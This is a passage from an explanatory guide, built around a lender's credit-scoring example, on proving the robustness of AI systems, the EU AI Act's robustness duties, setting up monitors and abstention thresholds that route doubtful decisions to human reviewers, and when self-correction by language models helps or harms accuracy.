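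The last row uses the same algebra as the zero-failure bound, so a limited sample can prove robustness only within a limited radius, even if the model gives the same answer every time.

Large samples take a long time to process. Certifying one photo took 110 seconds in 2019, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for a standard set of 50,000 photos at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Both *RRISE* and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) propose faster methods. The second paper also notes that the underlying model usually needs training on noisy data for the certificates to be useful.

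Noise also lowers accuracy. In the 2019 experiments on photos with 1,000 possible classes, σ = 0.25 gave 67% accuracy, and 49% of photos were both correctly classified and certified to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% of photos were both correctly classified and certified to a radius of 3.0. The system abstains if no answer clearly wins. It abstained on 12% of photos when it used 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can provoke abstentions, so the deployer needs enough staff to handle those cases.

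### Small controllers and large language models

The collision-avoidance networks from the competition, known as ACAS Xu, are close to ideal for formal verification. Each has 300 neurons, takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and chooses among five turn advisories. The properties being checked can cover whole regions of flight situations, not just small variations on one case. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 checks.

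Such a proof still covers only the network. It doesn't show that the sensors are accurate, that the pilot follows the advisory, or that the engineers chose the right properties. In other competition problems, the network includes a model of the machine's movement, so the proof covers both the controller and the machine. This works for systems whose state can be described with only two to six numbers, and the proof holds only as far as the model is right.

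Many credit and benefits systems also use a modest number of inputs, so useful proofs about them may be feasible. Some of the competition's problems involve checking whether an output always rises with a particular input. A lender with a small neural network could ask for a proof that an extra missed payment never raises the score. The minus sign in front of the missed payments already proves this for its three-term formula.

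Proofs of robustness are not yet feasible for large language models. Nazeri and colleagues attribute this to the models' enormous inputs and outputs, the randomness in how they generate text, and the rarity of the failures that matter. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verified properties of individual layers of GPT-2, a small model by current standards, but they write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". The bounds become too loose as they pass through the layers.

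One attempt to cover all of GPT-2 shows how limited such proofs still are. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checked whether the predicted next word stayed the same when the numbers representing the input changed slightly. Each input was only eight tokens (words or parts of words) long. With a safety multiplier of 2.0, it certified 40% of 50 samples. A multiplier of 1.5 had certified 54%, but the researchers raised it because it let false certificates through. Choosing a multiplier because it removed the errors in a test is sensible engineering, but it does not prove that the certified predictions are robust.

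Text also has no natural measure of how large a change is. Inserting "never" before "missed a payment" is a small edit that reverses the meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), no mathematical model yet adequately describes changes of meaning in text. It still predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible even for models with billions of parameters. But a better verifier can't prove a property that is false, and Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next word in 21% of cases.

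Dividing the work between a formula and a language model lets the lender prove what the formula does with any set of inputs, and test how reliably the model extracts those inputs from reworded letters. If the model made the whole decision, the lender would have only test results to rely on.

### The legal duty and the standards

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers may use backups to achieve this. Systems that keep learning need safeguards against biased outputs feeding into later decisions. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also guard against inputs designed to cause mistakes.

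The article sets no figure for any of this and doesn't require a formal proof. Tamponi and colleagues criticise the lack of metrics and thresholds. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions. The Act leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

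The standards don't fill the gap yet. By November 2025, Europe had adopted only one international document on robustness, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which gives an overview of assessment methods for neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues report that it describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no system can do. They expected a later part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, to add tests and metrics, but again only for neural networks. They propose general standards for shared terms and principles, and separate standards that name the relevant risks in each field. CEN's security standard, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026 and is still a draft.

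Until thresholds exist, a provider can formally comply even if its evidence is very weak. The checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes questions about whether the provider has documented its error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded tests under difficult conditions. These are good first questions, but a provider can answer yes to both even if the system did badly in the tests, so the buyer has to read the reports and set its own thresholds.

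### Questions for a supplier

| Question | Answer that should fail | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes did you test, how large were they, and what had to stay the same? | "It is robust to real-world noise." | There is nothing to check |
| How many separate cases and how many batches did you run? | "We had no failures in 10,000 runs." | These could be 500 runs each of 20 cases, or the best of several batches |
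| How did the system perform at each site? | "It is 94% accurate on average." | The average can hide a site like the buyer's |
| Which part of the system does the proof cover, and which property? | "Our AI is formally verified." | The proof may cover one small component |
| In what share of cases did the verifier finish? | "It found no violations." | It may have run out of time on most of them |
| What does the certified radius mean in our data? | "The radius is 1.16." | The number means nothing without units and a confidence level |
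| Will our cases go through the smoothed version? | "It's the same underlying model." | The certificate covers only the majority vote over noisy copies |
| What do you repeat after an update? | "The certificate covers the whole product line." | New weights or instructions can invalidate both tests and proofs |

A supplier that says it can't prove its system is robust has given an acceptable answer, and for a language model it is the correct one. The supplier should then offer test results on cases the buyer has chosen, and a contract that sets out what happens if the failure rate turns out to be higher than in those tests. The buyer should be more suspicious of a supplier that claims to have proved its language model robust to any rewording.

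## Setting up a monitor that flags doubtful decisions

A simple monitor compares the applicant's birth year with the one in the credit report. But someone has to think of each check like this in advance, and most of the lender's 2,000 wrong decisions a year have causes other than mistaken identity. A broader monitor estimates how likely each decision is to be wrong and sends the most doubtful ones to a loan officer before they take effect.

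### Signals the monitor can use

Many models produce a probability along with each answer. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that it is right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%. Often they don't match. In *Diagnostic Performance and Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, a test on x-rays of bone tumours, GPT-4.1 reported an average confidence of 91.1% but was right only 36.2% of the time. That model is old by now, but a buyer should ask for the same comparison for any system that states its confidence.

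A provider can correct a model's overconfidence after training. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the model's raw scores by a single number fitted to past cases, which might lower a stated confidence of 99% to 85%. This brings stated confidence closer to actual accuracy, but *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) points out that such corrections leave the order of the cases unchanged. If officers have time to review the 5,000 most doubtful files, they will get the same files with or without the correction.

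The lender's formula gives only a score. The score's distance from the threshold helps a little in identifying doubtful decisions, since a small input error can reverse a decision scored 1.9 but not one scored 3.5. To estimate the probability that an officer would reverse a decision, the lender needs several thousand past decisions that officers have re-examined with the full file. It can then fit a second model that predicts which decisions officers reverse.

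Confidence is least useful for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Suppose an extra zero turns the applicant's income from €40,000 into €400,000. Her score jumps from 1.8 to 19.8, so far above the threshold that the approval looks safe. The monitor should therefore also measure how much each application differs from past ones, for example by its distance from the hundred most similar. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes methods that combine this signal with confidence in a single score.

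Another signal is disagreement between models. The deployer runs several models on the same case and counts how many reach the same result as the system. The deployer can do this even if the provider reveals nothing about how the system works, because the comparison needs only the output.

When the output is text, a second model can check it against the source. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) trained models to do this for medical text. The training needed no labels from doctors because a language model wrote texts with deliberate errors of known severity. The study compared the models' assessments with physicians' ratings of 840 texts. The average F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts found with the share of alerts that are right, rose from 66% to 83%. But the test texts also contained deliberate errors, so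 the score doesn't show how many false alarms a hospital would get in daily work.

### When to abstain

A system abstains when it passes a case on instead of deciding it. Suppose a review costs €10, a wrong decision costs €300, and officers always find the error. If p is the probability that the decision is right, letting it through costs (1 − p) × €300 on average. Review is cheaper when this exceeds €10, so the system should decide only if

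p > 1 − (cost of abstaining ÷ cost of an error)

The threshold here is 1 − 10/300, or about 97%. This is Chow's rule, which *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces to work from 1970 and *Odds Law* (2026) gives in this form. The rule needs calibrated probabilities. If the model is overconfident, a 97% threshold lets through many decisions whose actual chance of being correct is much lower.

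Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the system decides alone, and usually also lowers the error rate among them. For the lender, the trade-off might look like this:

| Decide alone if confidence is at least | Coverage | Cases for review | Wrong decisions let through | Error rate among cases decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 0 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 98% | 2,000 | 1,300 | 1.3% |
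| 90% | 95% | 5,000 | 850 | 0.9% |
| 97% | 88.6% | 11,400 | 400 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 75% | 25,000 | 150 | 0.2% |

A perfect monitor would rank every wrong decision as more doubtful than every right one, so 2,000 reviews would be enough to find all 2,000 errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) attributes the gap between real and perfect monitors to five causes: inherently unpredictable outcomes, a model that is too weak, scores that rank cases badly, small samples, and a group of other problems that includes changed conditions and faults in training. A provider can address all of these except the unpredictability, so a buyer whose monitor performs badly should ask which cause is responsible.

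### Why most alerts are false

At the 97% threshold, the monitor flags 1,600 of the 2,000 wrong decisions (80%) and passes 88,200 of the 98,000 correct ones (90%). The other 9,800 correct decisions trigger false alarms, so only 1,600 of the 11,400 alerts point to a real error. This share, called the alert precision, is 14%.

In general,

alert precision = e × s ÷ [e × s + (1 − e) × f]

where e is the system's error rate, s the share of errors the monitor catches, and f the share of correct decisions it flags by mistake. With s = 80% and f = 10%, the error rate makes an enormous difference:

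| Error rate of the system | Alert precision |
|---|---|
| 85%, as in Michigan's computer-only fraud findings | 98% |
| 25%, as in a test with many planted errors | 73% |
| 2%, the lender | 14% |
| 0.5%, a very accurate system | 4% |

A provider that demonstrates its monitor on files with many planted errors can report a higher precision than the buyer will get in practice. The buyer should ask for s and f separately and calculate the precision using its own error rate.

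The formula also shows that the lender would gain more precision by reducing false flags than by catching more errors. If its monitor caught every error but still flagged 10% of correct decisions, precision would rise only from 14% to 17%. Precision would reach 62% if the monitor still caught 80% of errors but flagged just 1% of correct decisions.

People stop responding when too many alerts are false. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about a tool that alerts them to bleeding in the brain. Only 18.5% agreed that false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 33.8% thought the extra time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. Just two trusted the tool when it contradicted their first impression, which is when a correct alert would matter most.

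### Proofreading 1,000 radiology reports

A study published in June 2026 shows how much a monitor can gain by checking its own alerts. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, had language models look for contradictions and other mistakes in 1,000 real hospital reports. They planted no errors. They compared three designs:

- One prompt tells the model to find errors and discard false alarms at the same time.
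- A small, cheap model first extracts the findings and conclusions, and the main model then works as before.
- After the same extraction, the main model lists possible errors, and a separate pass checks each of them against the full report.

Physicians then reviewed every alert.

| Design | Real errors | False alarms | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% |
| Extraction first | 13 | 151 | 7.9% |
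| Extraction and separate verification | 14 | 74 | 15.9% |

The researchers say the number of flagged reports fell from 192 to 88, although their counts for the single prompt add up to 191. The number of errors found hardly changed. The drop in false alarms is large enough to be convincing, but with only 14 real errors, the true precision of the best design could be anywhere from 9% to 25%.

The single prompt sometimes produced false alarms about two legitimate comparison dates, or about a supposed conflict between a statement on the chest and one on the abdomen. Extraction and verification removed most of these alerts. In a sample of 30 false alarms from the best design, 16 were about differences in wording that did not change the clinical meaning, and 13 were about supposed conflicts without enough support. These alerts take more thought to dismiss than a misread date, so the workload may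 have fallen less than the number of alerts did.

Running the verification pass only on reports with possible errors also cut model costs from $9.72 to $5.57 per 1,000 reports. If each alert takes a radiologist a minute to review, the best design saves about $497 per 1,000 reports, nearly all of it in labour. Economising on the model would have been a mistake, because a cheaper one in the same design cut precision to 8.1%.

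The physicians in the study checked only flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors all three designs missed. If the 1,000 reports contained 15 errors, the best design was excellent, but if they contained 60, it missed three-quarters of them. A buyer can estimate how many errors a monitor misses by having people review a random sample of the cases it did not flag.

### Stanford's monitor for a brain-bleed detector

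Hospitals can't look inside the commercial AI tools they buy, so a team at Stanford built a monitor that needs only the tool's answers. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models of different designs to detect bleeding in the brain. They ran these sub-models on 2,919 head scans alongside a commercial detector approved for the US market. The number of sub-models that agree with the detector determines how much confidence the radiologist should have:

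| Detector's result | More confidence than usual | Usual confidence | Less confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

The researchers set these limits with radiologists after checking the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement. When confidence is low, the radiologist should ignore the detector's answer and read the scan as usual.

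On 1,479 scans, the detector was right and all five sub-models agreed with it. Most of these scans showed an obvious bleed or a clearly normal brain. On another 1,302 scans, at least one sub-model disagreed, and the detector was wrong on 454 of them. On the remaining 138, all five agreed with the detector and all were wrong. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes these as a small minority of 4%, which is their share of all scans. They make up 23% of the detector's 592 errors, and on these the monitor would have signalled the radiologist to be more confident.

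The team estimated the benefit for three levels of prevalence, the share of patients who actually have a bleed:

| Prevalence | Bleed reported: accuracy gain | Bleed reported: false alarms | No bleed reported: accuracy gain | No bleed reported: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The pattern depends on how common bleeds are. When they are rare, many reported bleeds are mistakes, so a second opinion catches many errors, while "no bleed" results are nearly always right, so alerts about them mostly waste time. The researchers saw a net benefit for "no bleed" results only at 30% prevalence.

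The gains are relative to the detector's own accuracy. If 40% of reported bleeds were real, a 38% gain would raise that share to about 55%, not 78%. The estimates also assume that a radiologist who gets an alert always reaches the right diagnosis. Experiments on overreliance suggest that people often don't, so the real gains are probably smaller.

A hospital that wants to use these results has to know how common bleeds are among its own patients. The researchers' count of 8,935 scans found bleeds in 34.8% of in-patients and only 6.5% of emergency patients. Stanford Medicine's summary nevertheless associates the prevalence at which "no bleed" alerts are useful with emergency departments, so a hospital with similar patients that followed the summary would switch on the alerts in the wrong department. The team's later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang,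 Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that performance also differed by gender, age and racial group. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends adjusting the thresholds of such tools locally where needed.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The 138 shared failures involved very faint bleeds or other features that looked like blood. Models tend to fail on the same cases, especially if they were trained on similar data, but using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 20% of the lender's 2,000 errors, and their misses are independent, only 4%, or 80 errors, get past both. If they miss the same errors, 400 get through, as many as with one monitor.

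Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but provide less of a check on each other. In a more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

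Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent opinions a panel is worth:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate logically, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had φ = 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

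When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The sentences were chosen partly because people disagree about them, so accuracy may be higher on clear-cut questions. Still, a deployer should not treat a unanimous panel as proof that a decision is correct.

Where an extra check helps most depends on what it can do. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven judges with a separate verification result. When at least five judges had agreed, the replacement never changed the outcome, so an additional vote is worth adding only in close cases. It can't correct an error that the whole panel shares. For shared errors, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes identifying the kinds of claim on which judges tend to fail together and checking approvals of such claims against sources.

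The lender has the same choice. A second scoring model that reads the same credit report will also count the stranger's missed payment. Comparing birth years or asking Nordtel brings in different information, which helps more than adding several models.

### Detecting drift

A monitor that checks single cases can miss drift, a slow change in the whole system. The lender can look for drift in the inputs, the decisions or the error rate.

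For inputs, lenders often compare the shares of applicants in a few bands with those at the time of development:

stability index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the share of applicants with less than two years at their address rises from 20% to 30%, the share with two to five years stays at 40%, and the share with more than five years falls from 40% to 30%. The index is 0.1 × 0.405 + 0 + 0.1 × 0.288 = 0.07. A common rule of thumb is that a value below 0.1 is stable and a value above 0.25 is a major change.

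To monitor decisions, the lender can set limits around the usual refusal rate. With about 1,900 applications a week and a usual rate of 30%, chance alone will nearly always keep the weekly figure between 27% and 33%, so a week at 35% needs an explanation. A lasting rise to 32% would stay inside the limits, but a running total can reveal it. Each week, the lender adds the difference between that week's rate and 30.5%, never letting the total fall below zero, and investigates when the total passes 5 percentage points. At 32%, the total grows by 1.5 points a week and triggers an alarm in the fourth week.

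The monitor's own signals can serve the same purpose. Fang, Johnston and colleagues suggest tracking how often the sub-models agree with the detector, since a change could point to new scanners or different patients. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes a "suitability filter", a statistical test of whether such signals differ enough between live and test data to suggest an unacceptable loss of accuracy.

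These methods are quick because they don't require knowing which decisions were right. But a change in the inputs doesn't necessarily cause errors, and errors can increase while the inputs look the same. For example, if a large local employer is about to close, applicants with the same income and payment history as before are more likely to default. The lender learns about defaults only months later, and only on loans it granted. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, radiology departments have a similar problem, and often rely on informal feedback and occasional audits that may not detect trouble promptly.

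The lender therefore also needs officers to re-examine a random sample of decisions. They need about 1,400 files to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 15 minutes per file, that is 350 hours of work, so the quick methods are still useful for deciding when to draw an additional sample.

### Who gets flagged

Doubtful cases are more common among some groups of applicants than others. For example, the monitor might flag 30% of the lender's applicants who moved to the country recently and have short credit histories, but only 9% of everyone else. The newcomers would wait longer for an answer even if their finances were just as sound.

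In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that a seemingly neutral threshold of this kind can lead to unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010. They compare two designs for doubtful cases, one that withholds the system's prediction from the officer and one that shows it with a yellow warning flag. They consider the warning legally safer, because applicants in both groups still get a decision informed by the model, but they don't claim that it leads to better decisions. Because people readily follow advice on their screens, a lender should test both designs before choosing.

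A dishonest operator could also use abstention to deny service to a chosen group and call it caution. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* shows that someone can train a model to report low confidence for that group while performing well overall. The buyer should ask for flag rates, waiting times and reversal rates for each group. If officers reverse 20% of flagged decisions in general but only 2% of those about newcomers, the monitor is delaying newcomers for little benefit.

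### Choosing the threshold

The lender can now set its threshold based on what reviews cost and what they achieve. An officer who spends 15 minutes per file can review about 6,000 files a year. If the officer costs €60,000 a year, each review costs €10, the figure used above.

| Raising the threshold | Additional reviews | Additional errors flagged | Reviews per error | Officers needed in total |
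|---|---|---|---|---|
| From none to 80% | 2,000 | 700 | 3 | 0.3 |
| From 80% to 90% | 3,000 | 450 | 7 | 0.8 |
| From 90% to 97% | 6,400 | 450 | 14 | 1.9 |
| From 97% to 99% | 13,600 | 250 | 54 | 4.2 |

The 97% threshold from Chow's rule assumes that officers always recognise an error. If they recognise only two-thirds of the errors in flagged files, each review is worth less, so the break-even chance of error rises from 3.3% to 10 ÷ (⅔ × 300) = 5% and the best threshold falls to 95%. It would fall further if officers also overturned good decisions. The lender should measure how often its own officers recognise errors and how often they overturn good decisions before setting the threshold.

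With only one officer, the lender can't raise the threshold much above 90%. Raising it to 97% would flag another 450 errors, of which officers would correct about 300. At €300 each, these corrections would be worth €90,000, and the additional reviews would cost €64,000, so hiring a second officer would pay for itself.

The result depends heavily on the €300 figure, and a lender that counts only its own losses will set it too low for refusals. A wrong refusal costs the lender only some interest, but the applicant may lose a house. If the lender values a wrong refusal at €1,000, the break-even chance of error falls to 1.5%, and the threshold for refusals rises to 98.5%. Refusals and approvals should have separate thresholds anyway, as Stanford's monitor treats "bleed" and "no bleed" differently.

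Officers also have to review a random sample of cases the monitor did not flag. At the 97% threshold, two officers have time for 600 such files a year. They would find about three errors, which is consistent with roughly 90 to 1,300 missed errors among the 88,600 unflagged decisions. Although this range is wide, the sample would still expose a monitor that misses most errors.

Applications also arrive unevenly. If a busy month produces twice as many alerts as the officers can handle, the lender can delay decisions, bring in more staff, or temporarily lower the threshold and log the change. If it does none of these, the officers will probably spend half as long on each file and recognise a smaller share of the errors, even though nobody decided to accept that.

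## Deciding when a system may correct its own answers

The lender's monitor can flag more applications than its officers have time to review, so a provider might suggest that the system reconsider the doubtful ones itself. This would be pointless for the three-term formula, which gives 1.8 every time for the same inputs. A language model that reads the file and decides can change its answer on a second pass, but the change may correct an error or introduce one.

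### Finding, locating and repairing an error

A system that corrects itself has to notice that an answer is wrong, find the faulty step and produce a better answer. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested these abilities separately. Three language models each solved 500 school maths problems, and Li then gave them back their wrong answers:

| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Repaired | Repaired after the model guessed the faulty step |
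|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

GPT-3.5 recognised most of its errors but repaired only about a quarter. Claude 3 Haiku repaired more errors than it recognised, presumably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer by itself. Li concludes that the models' guesses about the faulty step made repair harder for all three, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with the guesses and five without, a difference that could be chance with only 30 errors.

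A detector that identifies errors precisely may still do little to help a model correct them. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a detector flagged 200 answers, and 178 of them were wrong. When the researchers told the model that the flagged step looked suspicious, it corrected at most 11.8% of the errors, though it left nearly all the correct answers unchanged. A lender would find a detector this precise useful for sending cases to loan officers, but would gain little by asking the model to correct its own answers.

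Knowing the right answer doesn't necessarily help either. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models the correct solutions to problems they had got wrong and asked them to write themselves hints that didn't reveal the answer. When the models retried the problems with these hints, their overall accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points.

### Revising with and without outside information

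Researchers call self-correction intrinsic if the model sees only the original question and its own answer, and external if it also receives outside information.

| Source | Example at the lender | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A program multiplies monthly pay by 12 and compares the result with the income the model used | Finds the error and often locates it |
| Database | Nordtel's customer records | Can also supply the correct fact |
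| Person | The applicant, or an officer with the full file | Can supply facts that no record contains |

*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a program that checks each mathematical statement as the model writes it. If the two sides of an equation differ, the program interrupts the model, discards everything after the faulty line and adds a note with both values. The model then redoes the step itself.

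*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier research and concluded that models can improve an answer when they get reliable feedback, but have trouble producing such feedback about their own work, except on tasks whose answers are exceptionally easy to check.

An objection may contain no new information. A letter from Nordtel saying that an applicant was never a customer gives the system a new fact. But if she only writes "please check again", changing the decision would reward persistence. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the length of reply a model is allowed to write determines whether such pushback leads it to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one. Deployers should therefore test their systems with unfounded objections to right decisions as well as justified objections to wrong ones.

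### The break-even rule

Whether revision improves a system's accuracy depends on three numbers:

- p, the share of answers that are right before revision;
- r, the repair rate, or the share of wrong answers that revision makes right;
- b, the damage rate, or the share of right answers that revision makes wrong.

After revision, the right answers are those that survived plus those that the system repaired:

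new accuracy = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r

Subtracting p leaves a change of (1 − p)r − pb. Revision therefore helps only if

(1 − p)r > pb

The same condition can be written as r ÷ b > p ÷ (1 − p). The more accurate the system is, the more right answers it can damage and the fewer wrong ones it can repair. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that the repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate at 75% accuracy and more than 19 times at 95%. At the lender's 98%, it must be more than 49 times the damage rate, so even a system that repaired every error would lose accuracy if it damaged more than one right answer in 49.

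Solving for p gives a break-even accuracy of r ÷ (r + b). Revision helps a system below this level and harms one above it.

The rule treats every error as equally bad. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) adds a weight for damage and a penalty for the extra computing. If the lender considers spoiling a right decision three times as bad as leaving a wrong one in place, the repair rate has to be 147 times the damage rate before revision is worthwhile.

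### Logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five language models revise their own answers without outside information. They counted how many answers changed in each direction, which is enough to calculate the repair and damage rates:

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | r | b | Break-even accuracy |
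|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert-level exam | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice reasoning | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% | 88% |

Solving each logic puzzle means finding a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a list of conditions. This is hard, but checking a proposed set only requires going through the list. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 42 of its 57 wrong answers and made none of its 177 right answers wrong. A short program could do the same checking without mistakes, so a deployer with a task like this should use one.

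On the multiple-choice questions, revision changed 53 answers (13.25% of all answers) from right to wrong and 51 (12.75%) from wrong to right. The small drop in accuracy could easily be chance. But the model had overturned more than a third of its right answers, and anyone looking only at accuracy would think revision had done almost nothing.

This is even clearer on the expert-level exam, where the model first answered 22 of 200 questions correctly, then changed 17 of those answers to wrong ones and corrected 22 others. Accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%, but if each answer had been a decision about a different person, most of the people who first received a right answer would have ended up with a wrong one.

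Stav and colleagues had two language models rate 23 kinds of reasoning task by how easy the answers are to check. Revision tended to help more on tasks with higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.65). On film recommendations, which scored low for both checkability and the amount of reasoning needed, revision reduced accuracy by an average of 4.3 points. Lending is closer to film recommendations in checkability, since nobody can tell from the file alone whether an applicant will repay. But some parts of a loan decision, such as converting monthly to annual pay, are as easy to check as a puzzle.

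As an illustration, suppose Gemini 3 Pro's rates applied to the lender's more accurate system. Revision would correct 500 of its 2,000 wrong decisions but make about 3,400 of its 98,000 right ones wrong, so accuracy would fall from 98% to about 95%.

The real rates would differ, because loan applications aren't exam questions and these rates are based on only 15 repairs and 11 damaged answers. But even at the most favourable ends of both margins of error, revision would damage more than twice as many decisions as it repaired.

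More rounds of revision would lower accuracy further. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, by Liu and Meng, models repeated revision as a process in which answers switch between right and wrong at fixed rates. With Gemini 3 Pro's rates, the lender's accuracy would be 95% after one round, 93% after two and 91.5% after three, and would eventually settle at the break-even level of 88%. A provider that lets its system revise "until it is satisfied" should have to show that the later rounds help.

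### Why accurate systems have less to gain

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early warning about self-correction. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 maths problems correctly, but only 183 after reviewing its own answers. As Reitich points out, the number of correct answers GPT-4 changed to wrong ones can't be determined from these totals. It could be anywhere from 8, if GPT-4 fixed none of its nine original errors, to 17, if it fixed them all.

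In another version of the test, GPT-4 revised only the answers that the researchers knew to be wrong, so it couldn't make any right answers wrong, and its score rose to 195. A lender can't do this with live decisions because it doesn't know which ones are wrong.

In Li's experiment, the most accurate model, DeepSeek, repaired the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that stronger models make deeper mistakes, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker ones make more arithmetic slips. This is plausible but poorly supported. DeepSeek repaired five of its 30 errors (16.7%), so its true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other models' results. The models also classified their own errors. The break-even rule is a better reason for caution, because it applies even if strong and weak models are equally good at repair.

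In Zhang's results for 29 models with publicly available weights, the effect of unconditional revision varied greatly by task. It reduced accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Revision raised the maths accuracy of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by 25.5 points, even though it made 19.1% of the model's right answers wrong. Only about 17% of the model's initial answers were right, so there were few for revision to damage.

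The wording of the instruction matters too. Zhang tried five versions with 11 models on the reading questions, and all five reduced average accuracy. The neutral version reduced it least, while forceful encouragement to change answers added more errors than corrections. A buyer that tests one instruction therefore can't assume the rates will hold after the provider rewrites it.

### What an outside check adds

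Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired wrong answers and damaged right ones on three difficult sets of questions. When the model checked its answers by asking itself further questions, it repaired 40.8% of the wrong ones and damaged 7.5% of the right ones. When it looked up evidence, it repaired 47.1% and damaged 4.5%. Looking up evidence raises the break-even accuracy, below which self-correction repairs more answers than it damages, from 84% to 91%. At these rates, a system that is already right 98% of the time would still damage more answers than it repaired.

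Their test of a method called Reflexion is a more direct comparison, because they ran it both with and without external tools. On questions that require combining facts, Reflexion lowered accuracy by 11.2 points without tools and raised it by 7.2 points with tools, averaged over several models. On one set of maths problems, it lowered accuracy by 12.9 points without tools and raised it by 7.0 points with tools.

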